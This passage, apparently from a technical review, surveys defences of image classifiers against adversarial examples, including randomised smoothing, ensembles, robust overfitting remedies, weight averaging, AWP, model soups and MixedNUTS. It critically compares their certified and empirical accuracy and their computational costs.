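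Cohen and colleagues added noise of size σ to the training images. When they varied the training noise and kept the voting noise fixed, certified accuracy fell whether the training noise was lower or higher than the voting noise, though lower seemed worse. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that the smoothed classifier classified correctly and certified at each Euclidean distance.

| Noise σ | Unaltered images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
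|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28%→22% | 14% |

(The arrow in the last row marks the fall from 28% at a distance of 0.75 to 22% at 1.0.)

More noise extends the certificates to larger distances but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Even at the lowest noise level, that accuracy is 83%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinarily trained network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

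### Attacking and training the smoothed classifier

Adversarial training can improve the votes, provided that it targets the smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than their own version, which first attacks the average over the noise:

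$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \, \mathbb{E}_\eta \left[ p_y(x+\delta+\eta) \right]$$

Here p_y is the probability that the base network gives to the right class. The position of the logarithm matters a great deal. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that averages the losses, taking the logarithm before the average, and it did not work well.

Suppose an attacker in a two-class problem can choose between two changes to an input. The first lowers the right class's probability to 0.4 on every noisy copy, so every copy votes for the wrong class. The second lowers it to 0.02 on half of the copies and leaves it at 0.99 on the rest, so the vote is tied. The average loss is 0.92 for the first change and 1.96 for the second, so an attacker who maximises average loss picks the second, which is the less effective attack. The right class's average probability is 0.40 for the first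 and 0.505 for the second, so an attacker who minimises that probability correctly picks the first. Averaging probabilities also led to the right choice for the boosted pairs.

The attack estimates the average from a limited number of noisy copies. With one copy, it was weaker than plain PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger with more copies, but improved little beyond about 128. A gradient-free version, which needs only the network's outputs, gave unbiased estimates but was a weak attack, probably because those estimates varied too much.

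For training, Salman and colleagues used between one and eight noisy copies of each image. They computed an adversarial example against the smoothed classifier, added the same noise samples to it, and trained the network on the results. The certification procedure did not change, so the higher figures below come from more votes going to the correct class. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, and the best model was chosen separately for each distance.

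| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Trained on attacks as well (Salman and colleagues) | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| The same, with extra training data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a distance of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0.

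Salman and colleagues also attacked the earlier CIFAR-10 models, whose accuracy under attack was lower than the new models' certified accuracy. The first figure is an upper bound on the old models' robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound on the new models', so no later attack can overturn the improvement, apart from the small chance of false certificates. Comparisons based on attacks alone cannot be this conclusive, because attacks provide only upper bounds.

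Salman and colleagues certified 24% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 1.75, just enough to cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the customary budget. With ordinary adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' network keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Its true robust accuracy could be lower, while the smoothed classifier's is at least about 24% and may well be higher. Smoothing looks much better at 2/255, with 68.2% of images certified and 86.2% accuracy on unaltered images.

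Much recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for certification or to relax the requirement of a single noise level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, with certification nearly ten times as fast. A proof about a linearised network holds for the real one only if it accounts for the approximation error, so this step deserves more scrutiny than a plain vote count.

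### Why averaging several networks widens the lead

The base classifier can itself be an ensemble. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) average the logits of several networks for each noisy copy of the input, and the ensemble casts one vote per copy. The networks share an architecture and training method, differing only in their random seeds.

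Consider the gap between the right class's logit and its strongest rival's. Across noisy copies of one image, this gap varies around some average, and the copy votes correctly when the gap is positive. Averaging k networks leaves the average gap unchanged but reduces the variation. If ζ is the correlation between the noise's effects on any two members, the variance shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

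which approaches ζ as the ensemble grows.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the gap for a single network follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The network votes correctly on 84% of the copies, which gives a radius of 0.5. With ζ = 0.5, the results for larger ensembles are:

| Networks | Standard deviation of the gap | Correct votes | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 0.50 |
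| 3 | 0.82 | 89% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 92% | 0.71 |

Three networks already give about half of the possible gain. Horváth and colleagues also found in their experiments that three to five networks gave most of the improvement. Classifying more noisy copies with a single network helps much less, because the extra votes only make the estimate of the winning class's share of the votes more precise. In one of their calculations, going from one network to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%.

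The textbook argument for ensembles applies here. Earlier ensembles failed because the attacker could look for a change that hurt every member at once. In randomised smoothing, the averaging has to cope only with random noise, which the attacker does not choose, and the theorem covers the attacker's changes separately. Averaging doesn't help on an image where the average gap is negative, because less variation then makes the wrong class win by more.

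The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for single networks and ensembles of ten, all with σ = 0.5. "Consistency" training adds a penalty when the network's outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image.

| Training and number of networks | Unaltered images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Noise, 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
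| Consistency, 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency, 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| Salman and colleagues' method, 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| Salman and colleagues' method, 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

The ensemble gains four to eight points when its members were trained only on noise, and its accuracy on unaltered images also rises. The gain shrinks to about two points or less for adversarially trained members, whose votes already vary less, and disappears at a distance of 0.5. These figures come from 500 images, so two points is a difference of ten images. Horváth and colleagues' headline improvement of up to 45% in certified accuracy is relative, a rise from 6.6% to 9.6% at a distance of 1.75.

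They also report that the average certified radius rose by 5% to 21% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One of the works cited in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls this measure a poor metric in its title. Raising the vote share on an easy image from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.63σ to its radius, while raising it on a borderline image from 50% to 60% adds only 0.25σ. A method can therefore improve the average mostly by raising the vote share on images that were already safe.

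### Training the members to differ, and CEAR

Lowering the correlation ζ would help more than adding members. If each network is roughly linear over the range of the noise, ζ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two members' logit gaps. Perpendicular gradients would make ζ zero, and the radius would then grow with the square root of the number of members. This is a better justification for the gradient-diversity penalties in earlier sections, at least for Euclidean distance.

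In 2022, a different Yang and colleagues proposed diversity-regularised training, which applies the idea to smoothed ensembles by encouraging the members to have different gradients and large margins. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) write in *CEAR* that ensembles aggregating diverse predictions still lose certified accuracy steeply at larger distances.

CEAR, their own attempt to do better, trains five networks on another network's softened outputs, as in defensive distillation but at mild temperatures from 2 to 6. Each network gets a different level of training noise. CEAR then combines the networks' probabilities using either a geometric median or a weighted average. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the networks' lists of probabilities, so a single extreme network has little influence. The weighted average gives more weight to networks with higher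 certified accuracy on held-out images. Smoothing the combined classifier provides the certificate.

These are the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from each source. All the systems use networks with the same 110-layer design.

| System | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, as trained by Sadig and colleagues | 38% | 15% |
| Earlier weighted ensemble, as trained by Sadig and colleagues | 46% | 20% |
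| CEAR | 49% | 23% |
| CEAR with the same training noise for every member | 51% | 25% |
| Single network trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 43% | 22% |
| Ten networks trained on noise (Horváth and colleagues) | 49.8% | 29.8% |
| Single adversarially trained network (Salman and colleagues) | 58% | 38% |

CEAR gains 11 points over its own baseline at a distance of 0.5 and 8 points at 1.0, but that baseline is five to seven points weaker than Cohen and colleagues' original network, so the gains over the original are six points and one point. Giving every member the same noise level works slightly better at these two distances, but varying the noise works better at 1.5, where it certifies 15% of images compared with 11%. A single adversarially trained network from 2019 still does better at 0.5 and 1.0, so how the members are trained matters more here than how the ensemble combines them.

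Sadig and colleagues also attacked CEAR, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.03. Three of AutoAttack's attacks succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 96.56% against a single network. But they attacked the single network directly, whereas for CEAR they computed the attacks on one member at a time and tested how well they transferred. CEAR also adds noise at test time specifically to obscure its gradients. Changing every value by 0.03 moves an image a distance of 1.66, and the certificates at that distance cover only between 10% and 15% of images. Robustness is proven for that share, with the usual statistical confidence, but not for the much higher share suggested by the transfer attacks.

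## Combining and averaging models that are already robust

Most of the ensembles that failed combined networks that were fragile on their own. Adversarially trained members are each more robust to begin with, but a network loses some of that robustness if adversarial training goes on too long. Several kinds of averaging and regularisation help mainly because they counter this loss.

### Robust overfitting

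An ordinary image classifier's accuracy on new images usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, even after it fits the training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, although the loss on adversarial versions of the training images was still falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

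| Dataset and budget | Best accuracy under PGD | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training because the network still resists PGD on its training images and becomes less robust only on new ones.

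The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy under attack on held-out images. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% accuracy under attack from a ResNet-18, compared with 53.3% when they chose the best epoch on the test set itself.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack, which people saw as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. With the same architecture and attack, early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7%. TRADES fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains reported for newer training algorithms since PGD training.

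The usual methods for reducing overfitting did worse. At the end of training, a ResNet-18 with the best weight decay setting had 44.8% accuracy under attack. Blanking out a patch of each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Combining any of these methods with early stopping added little to early stopping alone. Only adding more data clearly helped. With 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, accuracy under attack reached 59.8% at the best epoch.

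### Averaging the weights along the way

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights θ′ follow a running average of the weights θ in training:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The trainer updates the average after every batch and uses the averaged weights θ′ for testing. With τ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. Each update is based on one batch of images, so the current weights fluctuate, and averaging smooths them out. The result is a single network of the same size.

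In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging raised the accuracy of PGD-trained models under AutoAttack by about six points. They kept the best checkpoint from each run, so much of this gain should be in addition to any gain from early stopping.

Weight averaging alone does not prevent robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that the averaged network also gets worse after the learning rate is cut, as we would expect once overfitted weights make up most of the average. Averaging still helped when extra data had removed the overfitting, so it must also help in another way, possibly by finding weights around which the loss is flatter.

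### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tries to produce that flatness directly. It reports that a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs reached 84% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 43% on the test images. The paper then measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move in random directions, with new attacks generated at each point. The loss was nearly flat in the weights until test robustness peaked at epoch 103, then grew steeper as the gap between training and test robustness widened.

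An example shows why flatness might matter. Suppose training can settle in either of two valleys of the adversarial loss. A small shift in the weights raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.60 at the bottom of the narrow valley, but only from 0.20 to 0.25 at the bottom of the broad one. Ordinary adversarial training favours the narrow valley because its minimum is lower. The broad valley is safer, though, because the loss has a slightly different shape on new images, as if both valleys had moved sideways.

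Adversarial weight perturbation, AWP, therefore trains against an attack on the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta+v,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here v is the change to the weights, and the constant γ limits it to a fixed fraction of the size of each layer l. The limit has to be relative because multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the network unchanged. For each batch, training goes through these steps:

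1. Run ten steps of PGD on the images against the current weights.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the average loss over the whole batch, up to the limit γ.
3. With the weights still shifted, compute the usual training update on the altered images.
4. Remove the shift and apply the update to the original weights.

Steps 1 and 2 are the inner steps, where the attacker moves, and steps 3 and 4 are the outer steps. Each image can have its own worst-case change, but a single change to the weights has to raise the loss over the whole batch. With γ at 0.5%, AWP flattened the loss about as much as random shifts as large as the weights, and those random shifts also made the network hard to train.

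The table gives the original AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Pre-training and RST, a method that adds unlabelled images, both use extra data.

| Training method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% |

Adding AWP improved every method by between half a point and three points. RST, already the strongest method, gained the least, perhaps because its extra images had already reduced overfitting. The results are slightly inflated because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test set, but this is true both with and without AWP.

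In a later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a wide ResNet trained with AWP had 53.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original 54.04%. AWP's advantage over plain PGD training was 3.5 points instead of 1.4, because their PGD baseline was weaker, at 50.13%.

Early stopping alone gives much of AWP's benefit. For a ResNet-18, AWP raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. But training without AWP reached 52.79% at its best epoch, so stopping there would have given about four fifths of that gain. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the improvement mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. It also found that large weight perturbations lower robustness, because the network has to use capacity to resist them. However, AWP raised accuracy at the best epoch too, to 55.39%, and none of the usual remedies for overfitting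 raised it by a comparable amount.

### Softer labels

Adversarial training normally gives an altered image the hard label of the original. A change of 8/255 can make a blurry cat look somewhat more like a dog, so the label "certainly a cat" becomes slightly wrong. A network that trains long enough to fit such labels has to memorise them. A robust teacher network can supply softer labels, such as 0.8 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog".

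In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that soft labels from a robust teacher reduced robust overfitting only when combined with weight averaging and a second, ordinarily trained teacher. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) found instead that the robust teacher's labels were enough on their own with well-chosen settings. It also found that the full combination became unreliable when the epoch at which averaging starts or the decay rate τ changed. Anyone who uses weight averaging should therefore tune it and compare it with a soft-label baseline tuned just as carefully.

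Unlike the student in defensive distillation, this one learns from PGD examples throughout, and the labels only adjust what it should answer.

### Why these gains are more credible

Early stopping, weight averaging and AWP all produce a single ordinary network. It uses no randomness, has no step that blocks the gradient, and was trained against strong attacks throughout. Standard attacks should therefore work on it about as well as on any other adversarially trained network. We can check this by comparing its accuracy under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. If a method adds real robustness, accuracy should rise under both attacks, and the gap between the two accuracies should stay about the same.

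The next table makes that comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Two of the methods in it, GAIR and A3, do badly. GAIR is a form of adversarial training that weights some training images more than others. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed A3 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. It is a small module that rescales the activations in a late layer of an adversarially trained network.

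| Network and training | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 56.33% | 53.08% | 3.3 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES with AWP | 59.27% | 56.17% | 3.1 |
| Wide ResNet, PGD training | 54.12% | 50.13% | 4.0 |
| Wide ResNet, GAIR | 58.99% | 44.04% | 15.0 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 49.12% | 44.28% | 4.8 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training with A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% | 11.4 |

AWP easily passes the check for gradient masking. A query attack was also weaker than PGD against the AWP networks, as expected when gradients aren't masked. GAIR scores nearly five points higher than plain PGD training when attacked with PGD, but six points lower under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the AutoAttack test, suspected obfuscated gradients. So adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a network's gradients remain useful for attacks.

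A3's gain shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues tried to avoid masking by building the module from differentiable operations, without the selection rule that had made k-winners-take-all fail, but the wide gap suggests that the module still makes PGD less effective. The 3.0-point gain may be real, but the network still falls short of the 50.49% that weight averaging gave a ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

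### Boosting with robust members

Zhang and colleagues' margin boosting builds an ensemble one network at a time and adds up the networks' logits. To train each network, the method searches for the change to each image that does the most damage to the summed logits of all the networks so far, including the new one. The new network then learns to classify the altered images correctly. It starts from the previous network's weights, which worked better than starting from scratch.

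The name comes from the margin, the amount by which the vote for the right class exceeds the vote for its strongest rival. Zhang and colleagues aim for the ensemble that maximises the smallest margin over all training images and all allowed changes to them. They prove that this can work under weaker conditions on the member networks than any other boosting scheme needs. It is enough that, for any weighting of the altered images, some available network does slightly better than chance on them, so no single network has to resist every change to an image.

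Their proof that the algorithm approaches the best possible margin has little relevance to real ensembles, because the error term grows with the number of pixel values and shrinks only with the square root of the number of networks. The experiments used five networks, but it would take more than nine million for that square root to exceed CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values.

| CIFAR-10 system | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD |
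|---|---|---|
| First ResNet-18 alone | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained together | 82.61% | 51.73% |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| Five ResNet-18s, margin boosting | 86.16% | 54.42% |

The ResNet-152 has slightly more weights than five ResNet-18s, so the comparison with a single large model is fair. Boosting gains 2.1 points under attack and 3.5 on unaltered images. Part of the gain under attack may come from a new loss rather than from combining networks. The boosted members were trained with a loss that also pushes down the logits of wrong classes, while the larger networks were trained with the ordinary loss. The new loss alone raised a single ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 50.95% to 51.86%.

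These results are for PGD, and AutoAttack would probably lower them by a few more points. But there is no special reason to suspect gradient masking, because the attack targets the sum of the logits, and this ensemble, unlike the randomised pairs of boosted adversarial training, uses that sum.

In 2023, Deng and Mu proposed a way to improve existing ensemble defences by further training. It gives particular members the adversarial examples that are hardest for the whole ensemble, and adds a penalty aimed at the members' worst errors. They reported improvements of up to 17%. These improvements are measured against the same ensemble before the further training, so they don't show whether a single robust network with as many weights would do better.

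### Model soups

A model soup averages the weights of several finished networks instead of their outputs, so it is no larger than one of them. This works only if the networks are closely related. Take a tiny network with two hidden ReLU units that computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

If a network has two hidden units with hidden weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and −1, swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives a network whose weights are all zero, which outputs 0 for every input. Networks fine-tuned from a common starting point usually keep their units in the same roles, so averaging their weights is much safer.

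In 2023, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues made "model soups" by averaging the weights of networks that were robust to different kinds of change, such as changes limited at each pixel and changes limited in Euclidean distance. By varying the proportions, they could trade one kind of robustness for another without training on all the attacks together. Some soups resisted a given attack better than the network trained specifically against it.

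This is needed because robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks over a range of perturbation budgets. The network that ranked first against changes limited per pixel value ranked only 16th against changes limited in Euclidean distance.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

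MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses the accuracy that adversarial training costs on unaltered images. It mixes the probabilities p of a robust classifier with the probabilities q of an ordinary, more accurate one:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\, q, \qquad \alpha > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate classifier give all its probability to one wrong class. The mixture still answers correctly if the robust classifier prefers the right class by a large enough margin m. That requires αm > 1 − α, or

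$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.6, the robust classifier's margin has to exceed 0.67. Suppose it gives an attacked image of a cat 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", while the accurate classifier gives "dog" 1.0. The combined scores still favour "cat", by 0.54 to 0.46. If the robust classifier gets an unaltered cat image slightly wrong, with 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", an accurate classifier that gives "cat" 0.99 corrects the mistake.

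MixedNUTS depends on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues found that robust networks tend to have this property. MixedNUTS strengthens it by reshaping the logits before mixing, using a function with three adjustable parameters. Neither network needs further training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on unaltered images rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87 points, so the gain is in ordinary accuracy, and the robust classifier supplies nearly all the robustness. Reshaping the logits pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which could weaken gradients, so it matters that Bai and colleagues used attacks adapted to the mixture.

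### How far to trust the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defences at a single perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues tested how much a stronger suite of attacks than AutoAttack would change such results. They collected several attacks that each search for the smallest change to an image that fools the model, and used a program to set the number of queries for each attack. They built the suites using 17 robust networks and checked them on 13 others.

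At the usual limits on the change to each pixel value, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, the new attack suite and AutoAttack gave results within one percentage point of each other on all 30 networks. On the 13 held-out networks, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. When the limit was on Euclidean distance, the new suite was stronger by 1.5 points on average, and it lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy under attack from 20.3% to 15.5%. The usual per-pixel accuracy figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks therefore look close to the lowest that current gradient attacks can reach.

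The order of the entries is less dependable. For Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the perturbation budget changed. Even when the budget limited the change to each pixel value, the network that ranked first over the whole range had 66.5% accuracy at 8/255, behind two others with 67.8%. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 images, so the 1.3-point gap is a difference of 13 images.

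Scionis and colleagues warn that all the attacks in their suite follow gradients, so the suite can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients. This matters for MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that adds a step to a trained network. For each internal feature, the step replaces values close to the feature's average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. If a feature averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.1, then 1.93 and 2.06 both become 2.0, while 2.2 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the image but give the attacker something to exploit.

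MeanSparse raised the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench from 73.71% to 75.28%. Nearly all of that accuracy comes from the large adversarially trained network underneath. The 1.57 points from the added step are the least certain part, because the step has zero slope inside the threshold, as rounding does, and so can block a gradient attack without moving the decision boundary. AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack is usually too weak to expose a difference this small.

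No independent group seems to have published an attack designed for MeanSparse, and neither MeanSparse nor MixedNUTS is among Scionis and colleagues' 30 networks. A suitable test would apply BPDA to the added step, and would also transfer adversarial examples from strong attacks on the original network without that step. If accuracy under these attacks fell to about 73.7%, adversarial training would account for the whole record.

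## What the methods cost to train, run and test

A real gain in robust accuracy may not justify the computation it requires. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one, and certified smoothing runs its network 100,000 times on a single image. People also tend to run weaker attacks on defences that take more computation to attack, which makes the results for those defences harder to trust.

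### One unit for every method

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication by weights. A forward pass multiplies once at each layer. A backward pass multiplies about twice, once to carry the gradient back to the layer's input and once to find the gradient for the weights. A forward-backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. The table below gives training computation in forward-backward passes per image per epoch, of which ordinary training needs one, and prediction computation in forward passes.

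PGD training with k attack steps takes k + 1 forward-backward passes per weight update, one for each attack step and one for the update itself. With seven steps, that is 8 passes. The attack needs gradients only for the pixels. If the software skips the weight gradients during the attack, each attack step takes as much compute as two forward passes instead of three, and the total falls to the equivalent of about 5.7 forward-backward passes.

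Training with a gradient penalty takes about as much computation as six forward passes, or two units. Computing the loss takes one forward pass, and computing its input gradient takes about one more. Backpropagating through both calculations takes about twice as much computation as the calculations themselves, which adds four. Training also uses more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of both calculations.

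| Method | Training | Networks stored | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, weight decay, logit squeezing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defensive distillation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input gradient penalty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One-step adversarial training | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD training with k steps | k + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | k + 1 | 1 (2 in training) | 1 |
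| PGD training with adversarial weight perturbation | k + 2 | 1 (2 in training) | 1 |
| Predictions from one network's layers, combined | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of M ordinary networks | M | M | M |
| Ensemble of M PGD-trained networks | M(k + 1) | M | M |
| Boosted pair, one member drawn at random | k + 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Robust network mixed with an accurate one | k + 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Soup of M PGD-trained networks | up to M(k + 1) | 1 | 1 |
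| Randomised smoothing with N noisy copies | 1 | 1 | N |
| Randomised smoothing over M networks | M | M | M × N |

These entries assume that all the networks are the same size. Running the members of an ensemble in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Weight averaging adds very little computation because it uses each weight once per batch, whereas training uses each weight for every image in the batch.

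Training is done once, but the compute used to run a model grows with every prediction. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 200 epochs takes 10 million forward and backward passes, counting one per image. PGD training with seven steps adds another 70 million, equivalent to about 210 million forward passes. An ensemble of three ordinary networks adds two forward passes per prediction, so its extra compute for predictions reaches that figure after 105 million predictions. Certified smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies per image reaches it after 2,100 images.

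### Checking the estimates against measurements

The table's figures are per epoch, so they don't account for any extra epochs a method needs. The Inception v3 networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with adversarial examples from frozen networks took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for the one-step version. This agrees with their other figures, since 450,000 updates with 16 images on each of 50 machines is 360 million images, or 281 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million. They attribute the slower convergence to harder examples and smaller batches. The difference was much smaller for Inception ResNet v2, which took 175 epochs compared with about 160 for a baseline.

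Tramèr and colleagues also argue that their method should take less compute per batch than one-step training. The frozen networks never change, so a trainer could compute their gradients once for the whole training set. With two frozen networks, only one batch in three would then need a new attack. Since the attack alters half of each batch, the compute per batch would fall from 1.5 units to about 1.17. But they didn't compute the gradients in advance, and they had to use smaller batches to fit all the networks in memory, so the Inception v3 version took about 50% more compute than one-step training.

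EMPIR, the voting ensemble with members of different precision, seems to escape the usual cost of three networks. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, put its extra computation and memory below 25%. For M full-precision members and N low-precision members with kᵢ bits each, their formulas are

$$\text{time} = M + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{speed at 32 bits}}{\text{speed at } k_i \text{ bits}}, \qquad \text{memory} = M + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{k_i}{32}$$

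The memory claim holds, since members with 32-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit weights together take 1 + 4/32 + 2/32, or 1.19, times the memory of one full network. The time claim depends on the hardware. Sen and colleagues put the running time of three low-precision members at 0.38 times that of one full network, which fits 4-bit arithmetic running eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic (3/8 is 0.375). On a chip without fast low-precision arithmetic, the three members take three times as long as one full network. They also claim "zero training overhead", although all three networks need training.

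Measured certification times for smoothing are consistent across papers. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) also reports about 15 seconds for CIFAR-10. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports 27.09 seconds for ImageNet with the same method on four V100 cards, or 108 seconds of total card time.

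Generating the noise can also be slow. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), which adapts the guarantee to rounding in computer arithmetic, reports that the standard method took 9.82 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a V100. Its own method took 31.70 seconds per image when it generated fresh noise for each one, but 9.87 seconds when it reused each batch of noise across the whole test set.

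Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 15 seconds each takes about 42 hours, which helps explain why some papers certify only 500. As expected from the table, the time grows in proportion to the number of networks in an ensemble. Horváth and colleagues needed 4.12 hours to certify 500 images with one ResNet-110 and 41.2 hours with ten. With the smaller ResNet-20, they needed 0.825 hours for one network and 41.3 hours for fifty.

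Two methods reduce the time needed to certify a smoothed ensemble. If the user needs only a particular radius, the system can classify a small number of noisy copies first, stop if the votes prove that radius, and draw more copies only for harder images. Each check of the votes could produce a false certificate, so the stages must share the permitted error. This staged sampling reduced average certification time by a factor of up to 55. The system can also run a few members of the ensemble first and skip the rest if those agree. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes running time as the main weakness of smoothing and also proposes choosing the number of copies for each image during sampling.

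### A ten-member ensemble on an embedded board

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a complete ensemble on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for machines such as vehicles. AdROD protects an object detector from printed patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign, so its robustness figures aren't comparable with those for image classifiers. For each video frame, a generator network produces weights for ten different detectors, and the system merges their results.

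Its cost unit is the time that the undefended detector takes per image, including the final removal of duplicate boxes. This is a measured time, not a count of forward passes. With K members, the total is

$$1.148\,K + 1.63$$

Each member adds 0.938 units for running the detector without duplicate removal, 0.169 for generating its weights and 0.041 for scrambling its input. A fixed 1.63 units cover merging the results and, apparently, one run of the original detector. Ten members therefore take 13.11 units. Counting only detector runs would give 11, so weight generation and merging matter, but running the members accounts for most of the total. The board processes 5.4 frames a second.

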